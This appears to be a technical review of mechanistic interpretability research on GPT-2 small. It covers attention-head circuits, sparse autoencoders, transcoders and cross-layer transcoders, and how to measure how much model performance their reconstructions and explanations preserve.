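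GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for people to inspect, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers all of them. The team trained dictionaries of latents on the attention layers, then picked the ten latents that each head's weights contribute to most and read the texts that activate them. In layers 0 to 3, these latents mostly responded to syntax, such as single tokens and pairs of tokens. The latents in the middle layers were more abstract. The last two layers still had some complex latents, such as ones for counterfactual statements, but those in the final layer were mostly for grammatical adjustments and completing common word pairs. The results show roughly what kind of information each head handles and how this changes with depth, but not what later components do with that information.

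### How much of GPT-2 this covers

Researchers have described circuits in detail for two behaviours of GPT-2 small, indirect object identification and greater-than comparison. Automatic searches have produced circuits for at least two more, subject–verb agreement and animacy. The two detailed circuits involve 31 of the model's 144 attention heads, including two that they share, and the greater-than circuit also uses four of its 12 MLPs. Head 10.7 is the only one of these components for which the studies measure how much of its behaviour on ordinary text is explained.

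The inputs used in these analyses are narrow compared with the varied web text GPT-2 learned to continue. The indirect object templates can generate tens of millions of sentences, but every sentence names two people and then names one of them again. The year task has about 92,000 possible prompts, which combine 120 nouns with 768 years in a single sentence pattern.

Each of the 31 heads, out of 144, has a known role on certain sentences but may do something else, or something more general, on all others, so the list doesn't show that researchers understand 22 per cent of GPT-2's attention. The share of GPT-2's behaviours that has been explained can't be calculated either, because nobody has a list of everything the model can do, or an agreed way to decide whether "completing a sentence with a name" is one behaviour or a hundred.

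We also can't add up the effects of the explained parts to find how much of the model is understood. Because of self-repair, removing three important heads together may have almost no effect on performance, and negative heads make the effects of other heads look larger or smaller depending on what else has been removed. Calculating a percentage for the whole model would require replacing all of its activity with understood parts, but the components described here are too few and their descriptions too imprecise.

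## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained on GPT-2

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on GPT-2's activations to get units that are less polysemantic than its heads and neurons. They run the model on a large amount of text, record the vector at one point in the network for every token, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from a few latents. A transcoder is similar, but it uses a few latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. Unlike a circuit traced on one sentence template, both methods apply to any text the model can process.

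### From a vector to latents and back

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two equations, shown here with simpler symbols:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the recorded vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and takes the dot product of the result with each row of the matrix E, which has one row per latent. It then adds each latent's bias from c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which gives the latents' activations, z. Each latent also has a column in D, which is a direction in the residual stream. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds b back to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

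Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, whose strength λ the researcher chooses. The actual goal is a low L0, the number of latents active on a token, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the activations, which changes smoothly.

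For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, whose directions in D are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let their rows in E be five times these vectors, with a bias of −4 each, and set b to zero. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the bias gives −1, 0 and 1, so only the third latent is active, and the decoder returns 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals the input.

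The other two latents could also have rebuilt this input, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8. If λ is 0.1, the penalty for that solution is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the third latent alone, so training favours the solution with fewer latents. The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Lowering the third latent's activation from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total loss falls from 0.1 to 0.0975.

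Gao and colleagues avoid it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. In the example, if the rows of E were as long as the directions and there were no bias, the encoder outputs would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the third latent, at its full value of 1. The researcher can also set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. A disadvantage is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it needs them or not.

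To check for shrinkage in trained autoencoders, Gao and colleagues fixed the choice of active latents and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed the input vector. These values were larger on average than the encoder's own in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two types, so TopK must also choose better latents. On GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than ReLU reconstructions with the same number of active latents.

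Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can both waste much of their dictionary on dead latents, which stop activating during training and then no longer improve. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. They largely prevented this by initializing each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder weights, and by adding a small loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live ones' remaining error.

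### Two sets of dictionaries for GPT-2 small

The most widely used set is Joseph Bloom's, which he released with *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). It has one ReLU autoencoder for the residual stream at the input to each of the 12 layers. Each autoencoder has 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the stream. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of web text in about three hours. Together the 12 autoencoders have about 450 million weights, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

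| Layer | Variance explained (%) | Active latents per token | Latents not dead (%) | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 12 | 80.0 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.4 | 15 | 83.4 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 19 | 80.0 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 26 | 86.3 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.8 | 33 | 97.7 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 44 | 99.7 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.9 | 50 | 100 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.1 | 57 | 100 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.6 | 65 | 100 | 3.45 |
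| 9 | 92.1 | 71 | 100 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1 | 54 | 100 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3 | 59 | 100 | 3.57 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. The last column gives the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of next-token prediction error, when the reconstruction replaces the real vector at that one layer. GPT-2 small's own loss is about 3.3. Whether a rise of 0.15 is small depends on the comparison.

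The top row is the easiest case because the vector entering layer 0 is only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. After that, the number of active latents mostly rises with depth. Later layers may hold more features at once, but Bloom's training settings may also be partly responsible for the rise. He used the same λ for every layer, although the vectors get longer from layer to layer. Since the squared error grows with the square of a vector's length and the penalty grows only in proportion to the length, the penalty had less influence on how many latents the later autoencoders used. Even so, the variance explained fell with depth.

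Bloom at first credited the low number of dead latents to a technique called ghost gradients, which trains dead latents to fit the remaining error. A reader then pointed out a bug in his code. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the technique had not been working as intended and that the later layers had few dead latents because he had made the dictionaries smaller. He still considered the autoencoders quite good.

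OpenAI released its own suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small with Gao and colleagues' paper. They use TopK, and most of the published experiments are on layer 8, with dictionaries from 2,048 to about two million latents. When k reached 512, close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, the autoencoders began to learn latents that were active on a large share of tokens and noticeably harder to interpret. The team trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so the dictionaries are probably missing any feature that depends on a longer context. The team raises the same worry about its GPT-4 autoencoder.

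### What the latents respond to

Bloom gives a few examples of latents from his dictionaries. One in layer 2 activates on the word "President" and raises the scores of presidents' first names. Another in that layer activates on the letter "c" when the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word. Layer 5 has a latent for short phrases of thanks or apology, and layer 10 has one for violence and conflict.

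Gao and colleagues found that most of the latents they examined in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable, on randomly chosen activations as well as the strongest. One latent is active when an unexpected token breaks a repeating pattern, and raises the scores of further breaks. Another is active inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and raises the scores of the tokens that close them. When the team set a profanity latent to negative values, the model produced significantly less profanity, though some remained where the model could copy it from the prompt.

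The most frequently active latents are less tidy. In each layer 8 autoencoder that Gao and colleagues examined, the two most frequent latents tracked position. One is active on about 40 per cent of tokens and becomes more active towards the end of the passage, while the other becomes more active towards the beginning. The next most frequent is a latent for the first token, where its activation is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. It is also weakly active on many later tokens, for reasons the team could not identify. A latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, also has strong activations that make sense but typical ones that do not. Looking only at the top examples would make both latents seem cleaner than they are.

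A layer's 24,576 latents are too many to label by hand, so labelling is automatic, usually with a method adapted from OpenAI's neuron survey. For example, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe each latent from the five texts that activate it most. They then scored the description on 20 texts that all activate the latent strongly. Like the neuron survey's score, this score is poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad.

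Gao and colleagues also used Neuron to Graph, an alternative that takes less compute, needs no language model and does penalise overbroad descriptions. The program takes a text that activates the latent and cuts tokens from the start, keeping the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding one at a time to see which matter. The result is a set of short patterns with wildcards, and counting how often they match text where the latent is inactive takes little compute. The patterns were most accurate for large dictionaries with few active latents, and for early layers. They can describe a latent for the phrase "can't stop" but not one for violence.

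### Training on the model's predictions

The standard loss weighs each part of a vector by its size, and size is a poor guide to what the model uses. If a large component of the stream has no effect on later layers, the autoencoder still has to spend latents on it, and it may neglect a small component that matters a great deal. Braun and colleagues therefore suspected that standard latents describe the training text as much as the model's computation. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with three different losses:

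- **standard:** squared error at the chosen layer + L1 penalty
- **end-to-end:** KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction inserted + L1 penalty
- **end-to-end with downstream:** the end-to-end loss + β × squared error averaged over the later layers

GPT-2's weights stay fixed in all three, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The table compares autoencoders that raise the model's loss by similar amounts. Each began with 46,080 latents.

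| Layer | Training | Active latents per token | Latents not dead | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | with downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | with downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
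| 10 | end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | with downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

With about half as many active latents, or fewer, end-to-end training preserves the model's predictions about as well as the standard method. The match is least close in layer 10, where the downstream version also degraded the predictions somewhat more. A larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve the standard method. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

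The plain end-to-end version has a serious flaw, which is that its reconstructions led to nearly the right predictions while activations in the layers between were far from the original. The autoencoder may have found a vector that produces the same output through computations the model doesn't normally perform. A second training run also produced quite different latents. Braun and colleagues added the downstream term to prevent these unusual computations. It brought the error in later layers close to that of the standard method and kept most of the reduction in active latents.

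The downstream version's latents scored no worse on automatic labelling than the standard version's. Among autoencoders with a similar rise in loss, the downstream latents were easier to label in layers 2 and 6 and about as easy in layer 10. Standard dictionaries also contained more latents that pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. Some of the fine distinctions in a standard dictionary therefore probably reflect real patterns in the text that make little difference to GPT-2's predictions.

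### Transcoders and circuits through MLPs

Building circuits out of latents requires tracing how one latent affects another, which is hard when there is an MLP between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP and another latent after it. Patching on one sentence might show that the first helps to activate the second. But the first latent acts through thousands of non-linear neurons, so its effect depends on the rest of the MLP's input. The experiment therefore does not show whether Polish surnames would have the same effect in other sentences, or whether English surnames would have it too.

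A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing the vectors around it. It has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to produce the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − (Dz + b)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the only non-linear step between an earlier latent and a later one at the same token is the later latent's own ReLU. The earlier latent i adds its decoder direction dᵢ to the stream, scaled by its activation, and the later latent j takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder row eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

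zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ, the activation of latent i, depends on the text. Researchers can calculate the dot product from the weights without running the model. If the dot product is 0.5 and latent i has an activation of 4, then i contributes 2 to j on that token. If the dot product is zero, i never contributes directly to j. For a contribution that passes through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's weights and its attention share. Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent, keep its largest contributors, and repeat the step for each of those to build a circuit back to the input.

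They can also take the dot product of a latent's encoder row with each token embedding in the vocabulary. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests a latent for Eastern European surnames, which the team found without looking at any text.

The researchers also ran blind case studies, in which they picked a random latent from GPT-2 small's layer 8 transcoder and tried to work out what it responds to without seeing the text. For latent 355, they traced the circuit back to semicolons at the current token, years such as 1973 just before it, and surnames and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at its top examples, these included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Latents in the first layer mostly stand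 for single tokens, so knowing which of them are active reveals much of the hidden text. The team ran most of its case studies under a stricter rule that excluded this information.

Their method treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can trace what a head copies into a latent but not why the head attended to that position. The transcoders also only approximate the MLP layers they replace, though on GPT-2 small and two larger models they raised the loss no more than autoencoders with as many active latents. That comparison may slightly favour transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate on them.

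Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than task, where Hanna and colleagues had found that the neurons of MLP 10 produce a cutoff at the right year only in combination. In the transcoder for the same MLP, single latents are active for a range of starting years and raise the scores of the years that follow. A handful of these latents recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. Performance dropped sharply when the team added the 24th latent, which raises the scores of all years alike, and the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

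Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how different transcoder latents are from neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but none for GPT-2. In late layers, latents that closely match a single neuron account for around half of all latent activity, and the other latents vary more between training runs.

### A cross-layer transcoder on the greater-than task

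If several MLPs in a row contribute to the same result, separate transcoders may each represent the same step. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this because each latent reads from one layer's MLP input and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 small and, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, checked it against the greater-than circuit. The transcoder has 49,152 latents per layer, or 589,824 in all, and an L0 of 79. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59 per cent, presumably the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction stays the same when the transcoder replaces its MLPs.

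Goodfire selected latents using a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", taking the 16 that contributed most to each of the ten most likely continuations. For each latent, the team then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much the latent raised or lowered the score of every possible ending. They also read the texts that most strongly activated each latent.

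The latents that contributed most did concern larger numbers. In ordinary text, one in layer 8 activates just before the larger years in a passage full of dates, including a year in Roman numerals. Another activates before the largest number in a series of years, prices or percentages. Goodfire found these without the path patching that Hanna and colleagues needed.

But the latents do not reproduce the mechanism that Hanna and colleagues described, in which the pattern of raised and lowered scores shifts with the starting year. The layer 8 latent mostly promotes endings above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 after 1790, which is incorrect. Other latents are extremely narrow. One affects the scores only for starting years ending in 06 to 14, and another only for those ending in 11. Goodfire compares such latents to entries in a lookup table and suspects that other prompts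 would reveal many more of them. One influential latent promotes small numbers, which is wrong for the task.

Several latents have no counterpart in the earlier analysis. One favours even endings after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it activates before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another favours multiples of five. These latents may be real parts of GPT-2's number handling that the neuron analysis missed, since a year can be more or less likely for reasons other than being later. They may also be a product of how the transcoder divides up the computation.

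The layers involved seem to differ too. All nine latents Goodfire describes are in layers 7 to 9 if it numbers latents consecutively through the layers, as the one layer it states suggests. Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 directly raised the years' scores. A cross-layer latent can write to the outputs of later MLPs, so the transcoder may attribute to layer 8 some work that the model does in layer 10.

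Goodfire notes that for many latents, the calculated effects on the scores do not match the top examples, but does not explain why. The team chose clear examples by hand and looked only at the final token, so they did not test whether the transcoder recovers how the starting year reaches that token. Their evidence consists of calculated contributions and example texts, without experiments that switch latents off.

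### Searching the latents for the cause of a mistake

If latents are meaningful units, they might show why a model fails. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested this on GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, using Bloom's layer 8 dictionary. The researchers generated 300 prompts such as "John gave a drink to" from four templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. They counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name, which gave 239 successes and 61 failures. They averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens of every prompt and looked for latents that differed between the two groups.

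After a strict correction for multiple testing, 146 of the 24,576 latents differed significantly. The strongest was latent 17,491, active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, automatically labels it as responding to cryptographic keys. None of the prompts concerned encryption, but in 45 of them the object was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of those 45, or 93 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the rest.

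This suggests a neat story, in which the model takes house keys for encryption keys and loses track of the names. The researchers put it through three checks:

- They removed the latent's contribution from the stream at every token of the 45 prompts. If it caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead it went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, a change of one prompt.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the 100 most distinctive latents and another to predict it from the raw 768 numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.927 and 0.929, so the dictionary added no predictive power.
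- They repeated the study with five random sets of prompts. "The keys" caused trouble every time, with failure rates between 75 and 93 per cent, but latent 17,491 came out on top in only one of the five.

The effect of the phrase is therefore real, and the latent is at most a sign of it. The researchers suggest that the damage may happen before layer 8 or involve many latents together. A simpler explanation, which they did not test, may be that the model often continues "The keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". The scoring counts this as a failure even if the model still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

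Only 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects produced wrong answers, and only five latents differed significantly between the failures and the successes. The researchers found no clear explanation for the failures.

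## How much of a model's performance the learned latents preserve

When researchers replace a model's real vectors with a dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions get worse. The damage can look trivial or severe, depending on the scale used to measure it. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 preserves 98.2 per cent of the model's performance on one scale and 10 per cent on another.

### Variance, loss and compute

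Variance explained compares the vectors and ignores the model's predictions:

variance explained = 1 − (total of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total of ‖x − m‖²)

Here x is the real vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, m is the average vector, and the totals run over many tokens. The score is 0 for a dictionary that always returns m and 1 for a perfect one. Like the standard training loss, this measure gives more weight to large components than to useful ones. In Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the layer 11 dictionary explains slightly more variance than the layer 7 one but harms the model's predictions more.

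Loss recovered is based on the predictions:

loss recovered = (D − R) / (D − O)

O is the original model's loss, R is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and D is the loss after researchers remove the activations at that point, usually by setting them to zero. If O is 2, R is 3 and D is 13, the loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

This is a larger loss of ability than it sounds. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14 per cent, and a loss of 3 to 5 per cent. The score is high because its baseline is the destroyed model, which performs very badly. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 13 does worse than chance.

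Gao and colleagues object to using this baseline for the residual stream because even a very poor account of the model can score well against it. Replacing the model's activity with an average gives a milder baseline, but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between interpretability researchers, one participant notes that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from that baseline to GPT-4's performance.

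Loss recovered works for comparing two dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, because D and O are then fixed and it ranks the dictionaries exactly as R does. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes dictionaries with fewer parameters, still reports it, with a zero baseline, as one of three main measures.

Gao and colleagues prefer to compare the damaged model with a weaker intact one:

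compute-equivalent score = (compute needed to train a model to loss R) / (compute used to train the original)

The numerator requires a rule for how loss falls with compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on an extended version of GPT-2's training text, with the same vocabulary. They found that a well-chosen model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute. If the original model also follows this law, the score is

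(O / R)²⁰

because 1/0.05 is 20. A rise of just 5 per cent in the loss therefore means a score of 38 per cent. In the example with losses of 2 and 3, the score is 0.0003. The reconstruction that "recovered" 91 per cent of the loss leaves a model no better than one trained with 0.03 per cent of the compute.

### A conversion for GPT-2 small

Bloom reports losses but no compute-equivalent scores. Applying the formula to his figures gives (3.3/3.45)²⁰ = 0.41 for layer 7 and (3.3/3.57)²⁰ = 0.21 for layer 11. By this arithmetic, GPT-2 small performs like a model trained with 41 per cent of its compute when it uses the layer 7 reconstruction, and 21 per cent when it uses the layer 11 reconstruction. Loss recovered would be about 98 and 96 per cent with uniform guessing as the baseline, and higher with a worse baseline.

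These scores are sensitive to rounding, since Bloom gives the original loss only as 3.3. The true value could be from 3.25 to 3.35, although it is unlikely to be much above 3.32, the loss with the layer 0 reconstruction, because a reconstruction should not normally improve the model.

| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Score if original loss is 3.25 | Score if 3.30 | Score if 3.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
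| 0 | 3.32 | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| 3 | 3.48 | 25% | 35% | 39% |
| 7 | 3.45 | 30% | 41% | 46% |
| 11 | 3.57 | 15% | 21% | 23% |

At 3.35, layer 7 would score 56 per cent and layer 11 would score 28 per cent, but layer 0 would score an implausible 120 per cent.

The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all pure power-law fits give an exponent of about 0.05. Other fits include an irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text is partly unpredictable, and their exponents apply only to the rest of the loss. If, for illustration, 1.7 of GPT-2's loss were irreducible and the rest fell as C^(−0.15), layer 7 would score 55 per cent and layer 11 would score 35 per cent.

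*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law with the one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The two laws have similar slopes up to about 10²² FLOP but diverge strongly below 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. GPT-2 small's training compute, estimated at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is not far above that range, so the scores for GPT-2 are rough. But on any of these assumptions, replacing the stream at one late layer loses the equivalent of a large part of the model's training.

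### GPT-4 and how much is enough

OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million latents and covers the residual stream at a single layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stream at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. A footnote adds, for completeness, that the reconstruction recovers 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zeroing the stream. The two results are compatible. If the scaling exponent of 0.05 also holds for GPT-4, training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by only 12 per cent. That increase would correspond to 98.2 per cent recovery if zeroing the stream raised the loss to nearly eight times its original value.

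GPT-2's higher scores do not mean that Bloom's dictionaries are better, because larger models are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents. Larger models also have more capabilities that can be lost. Much of next-token prediction is easy, so a model that kept only a small part of its mechanisms could still get most common words right, and its loss would rise only a little. A dictionary of 16 million latents is unusually large, so most dictionaries for large models probably score below a tenth. This is hard to check because the conversion requires the original loss and a scaling curve for similar models, and many papers report only loss recovered.

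Researchers disagree about how high the score needs to be. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that the important part of GPT-4 is whatever weaker models lack. By the sceptic's rough calculation, an explanation that preserves less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance reduces it to the level of GPT-3.5. This percentage is measured against a baseline that predicts from the frequency of single tokens or pairs, which is much harder to beat than a zeroed stream. An explanation that preserves 90 per cent might therefore cover only what a weaker model can also do, so the sceptic would want about 99 per cent.

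Another participant replies that GPT-4 may get a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, and is probably not slightly better everywhere. Explaining those few things could be valuable even if the dictionary does poorly on the rest of the web. The same participant adds that explaining an important part of how a model does something can be useful even if the rest remains unexplained. A dictionary with a low compute-equivalent score could therefore still help researchers find out, say, why a model refuses certain requests.

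This is a good defence of using dictionaries on narrow tasks, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim to have disentangled the whole model. A narrow task can also be more demanding than average text. If a problem takes ten steps and the model is only 90 per cent reliable at each step when using the reconstruction, the model solves only about 35 per cent of problems.

### Repairing the model around a reconstruction

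Part of the damage may come from the experiment rather than from gaps in the dictionary. The later layers receive a vector slightly different from those in training, and they may process it badly even if it contains the right information. The dialogue's participants disagree about how much this matters. The sceptic suspects that most of the damage shows that the explanation is wrong, but would accept experiments that retrain the rest of the model around the explanation.

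Several studies from 2025 come close to such an experiment. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) recommends training a dictionary in the standard way and then fine-tuning it briefly to preserve the model's predictions. In the same study, small trainable corrections to the output of an ordinary dictionary gave about 60 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning, but added little to a dictionary that was already fine-tuned. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on predictions can also improve transcoders inserted into small models.

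*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the dictionary fixed and makes small changes to the language model's weights, learned from 15 million tokens. Across the dictionaries and models tested, this closed 30 to 55 per cent of the gap between the model's original loss and its loss with the dictionary's reconstruction. An equal gain on Bloom's layer 7 dictionary would raise its compute-equivalent score from 41 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent.

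These results suggest that a substantial part of the performance loss comes from a mismatch that a little training can fix. They are weaker evidence about the original model, because an adapted model may have learned to compensate for missing information. Its weights have also changed, so a circuit traced through it may differ from the original's.

A reconstruction can contain information that the model cannot use without adaptation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works on GPT-2 small's residual stream after block 8, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Its training method is designed to preserve what a newly fitted predictor could read from the residual-stream vector. The paper looks for settings that reduce the damage to such predictors by at least 10 per cent while keeping reconstruction error within 1 per cent of the standard method's. The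 mathematical guarantee covers only new predictors fitted to the reconstructions, and the paper warns that it does not cover GPT-2's own later layers. A high score on this measure would therefore not make up for a low score when the reconstructions are substituted into GPT-2.

### Replacing many layers at once

The scores above come from replacing activity one layer at a time. Tracing latents from input to output means replacing activity at many layers, and the errors can compound. For example, the reconstruction at layer 4 changes the input to every later block. The autoencoder at layer 5, which was trained on unaltered vectors, may then activate the wrong latents and add its own error.

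If the rises in loss in Bloom's table were additive, using all 12 reconstructions together would raise the loss by 1.67, to about 5.0, and give a compute-equivalent score of 0.03 per cent. The real rise would be smaller if the layers mostly lost the same information, since it can be lost only once, and larger if later autoencoders failed badly on vectors disturbed by earlier reconstructions.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report how much the loss rises when one component at a time is replaced in Pythia 160M, an open model roughly the size of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the sixth layer raised the loss to about that of a version of Pythia saved after 10 per cent of its training data. A transcoder in place of that layer's MLP raised it less, to about that of a version saved after 25 per cent. One reason is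 probably that the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers, while an MLP only adds to it. These figures are approximate because Pythia's loss on the test prompts did not fall steadily during training.

Paulo and Belrose expected that rewriting every MLP would make Pythia completely unusable, so they worked on only one. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder can replace all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLPs together. It probably changed the model's top prediction on about two tokens in five, which gives some idea of how much a full replacement degrades a model.

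### Running the model on its explanations

In all these experiments, an encoder computes the latents' activations from the model's own vector, so the scores don't depend on whether anyone can interpret the latents. A stricter test replaces those activations with ones predicted from written explanations of the latents. If the explanations are complete and correct, the model should work as well as it does with the encoder's activations.

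Gao and colleagues tried this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the short text patterns from Neuron to Graph as explanations. A pattern predicts an activation s for each token, which they multiplied by a constant

c = E[s·a] / E[s²]

where a is the latent's real activation and E stands for the average over tokens. This value of c gives the smallest average squared error, (a − c·s)². If a pattern often matches text where the latent is inactive, c is small and its predictions have less influence.

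In the best case, GPT-2 running on predicted latents outperformed a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous one. Larger dictionaries with fewer active latents gave better results. But the predicted latents still failed to recover most of the performance that the autoencoder's own reconstruction preserved.

Paulo and Belrose used explanations in ordinary English, which can express themes that the patterns cannot, for the 32,768 latents of their Pythia transcoder. They proceeded in four steps:

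1. A language model explained each latent in one sentence, as in OpenAI's neuron survey.
2. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a new text, and rated from zero to ten how strongly the latent should activate on the last token.
3. The researchers adjusted the ratings so that each latent's predicted activations had roughly the same distribution as its real ones, because Llama predicted high activations far too often.
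4. They kept the 32 highest predictions, ran them through the transcoder's decoder and inserted the result into Pythia.

When every latent was predicted in this way, Pythia's loss matched that of a version trained on 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Replacing the MLP's output with zeros gave a similar result, so the explanations recovered almost none of the MLP's contribution to performance. Without the adjustment in step 3, Pythia performed as though it had barely been trained.

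Deleting the MLP altogether still leaves a score of 10 to 15 per cent, so the transcoder preserves less of the MLP's contribution than its score of 25 per cent might suggest. Researchers who replace only one component need this kind of baseline to interpret even a compute-equivalent score.

The main problem was false positives. Only 32 latents are active on any token, but the predictor correctly ruled out only about 80 per cent of the inactive ones, leaving roughly 6,500 false positives per token. Even at 99 per cent, it would have predicted more than 300 active latents, about ten times the true number. The adjustment removed many of the false positives, but it also removed correct predictions.

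An explanation can therefore do well in an ordinary labelling test and still fail this one. If a test uses equal numbers of active and inactive examples, an explanation that wrongly matches 1% of inactive texts seems nearly perfect. Across tens of thousands of latents, that error rate would mean that hundreds are wrongly marked as active on each text, too many to preserve the model's performance.

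The result may understate the quality of the explanations, because Paulo and Belrose based the adjustment on only 10,000 predictions per latent. When they instead used the distribution of real activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than one with its MLP zeroed. They expected more predictions to help in the same way, but their experiment had already taken 327 million and they couldn't run ten times as many.

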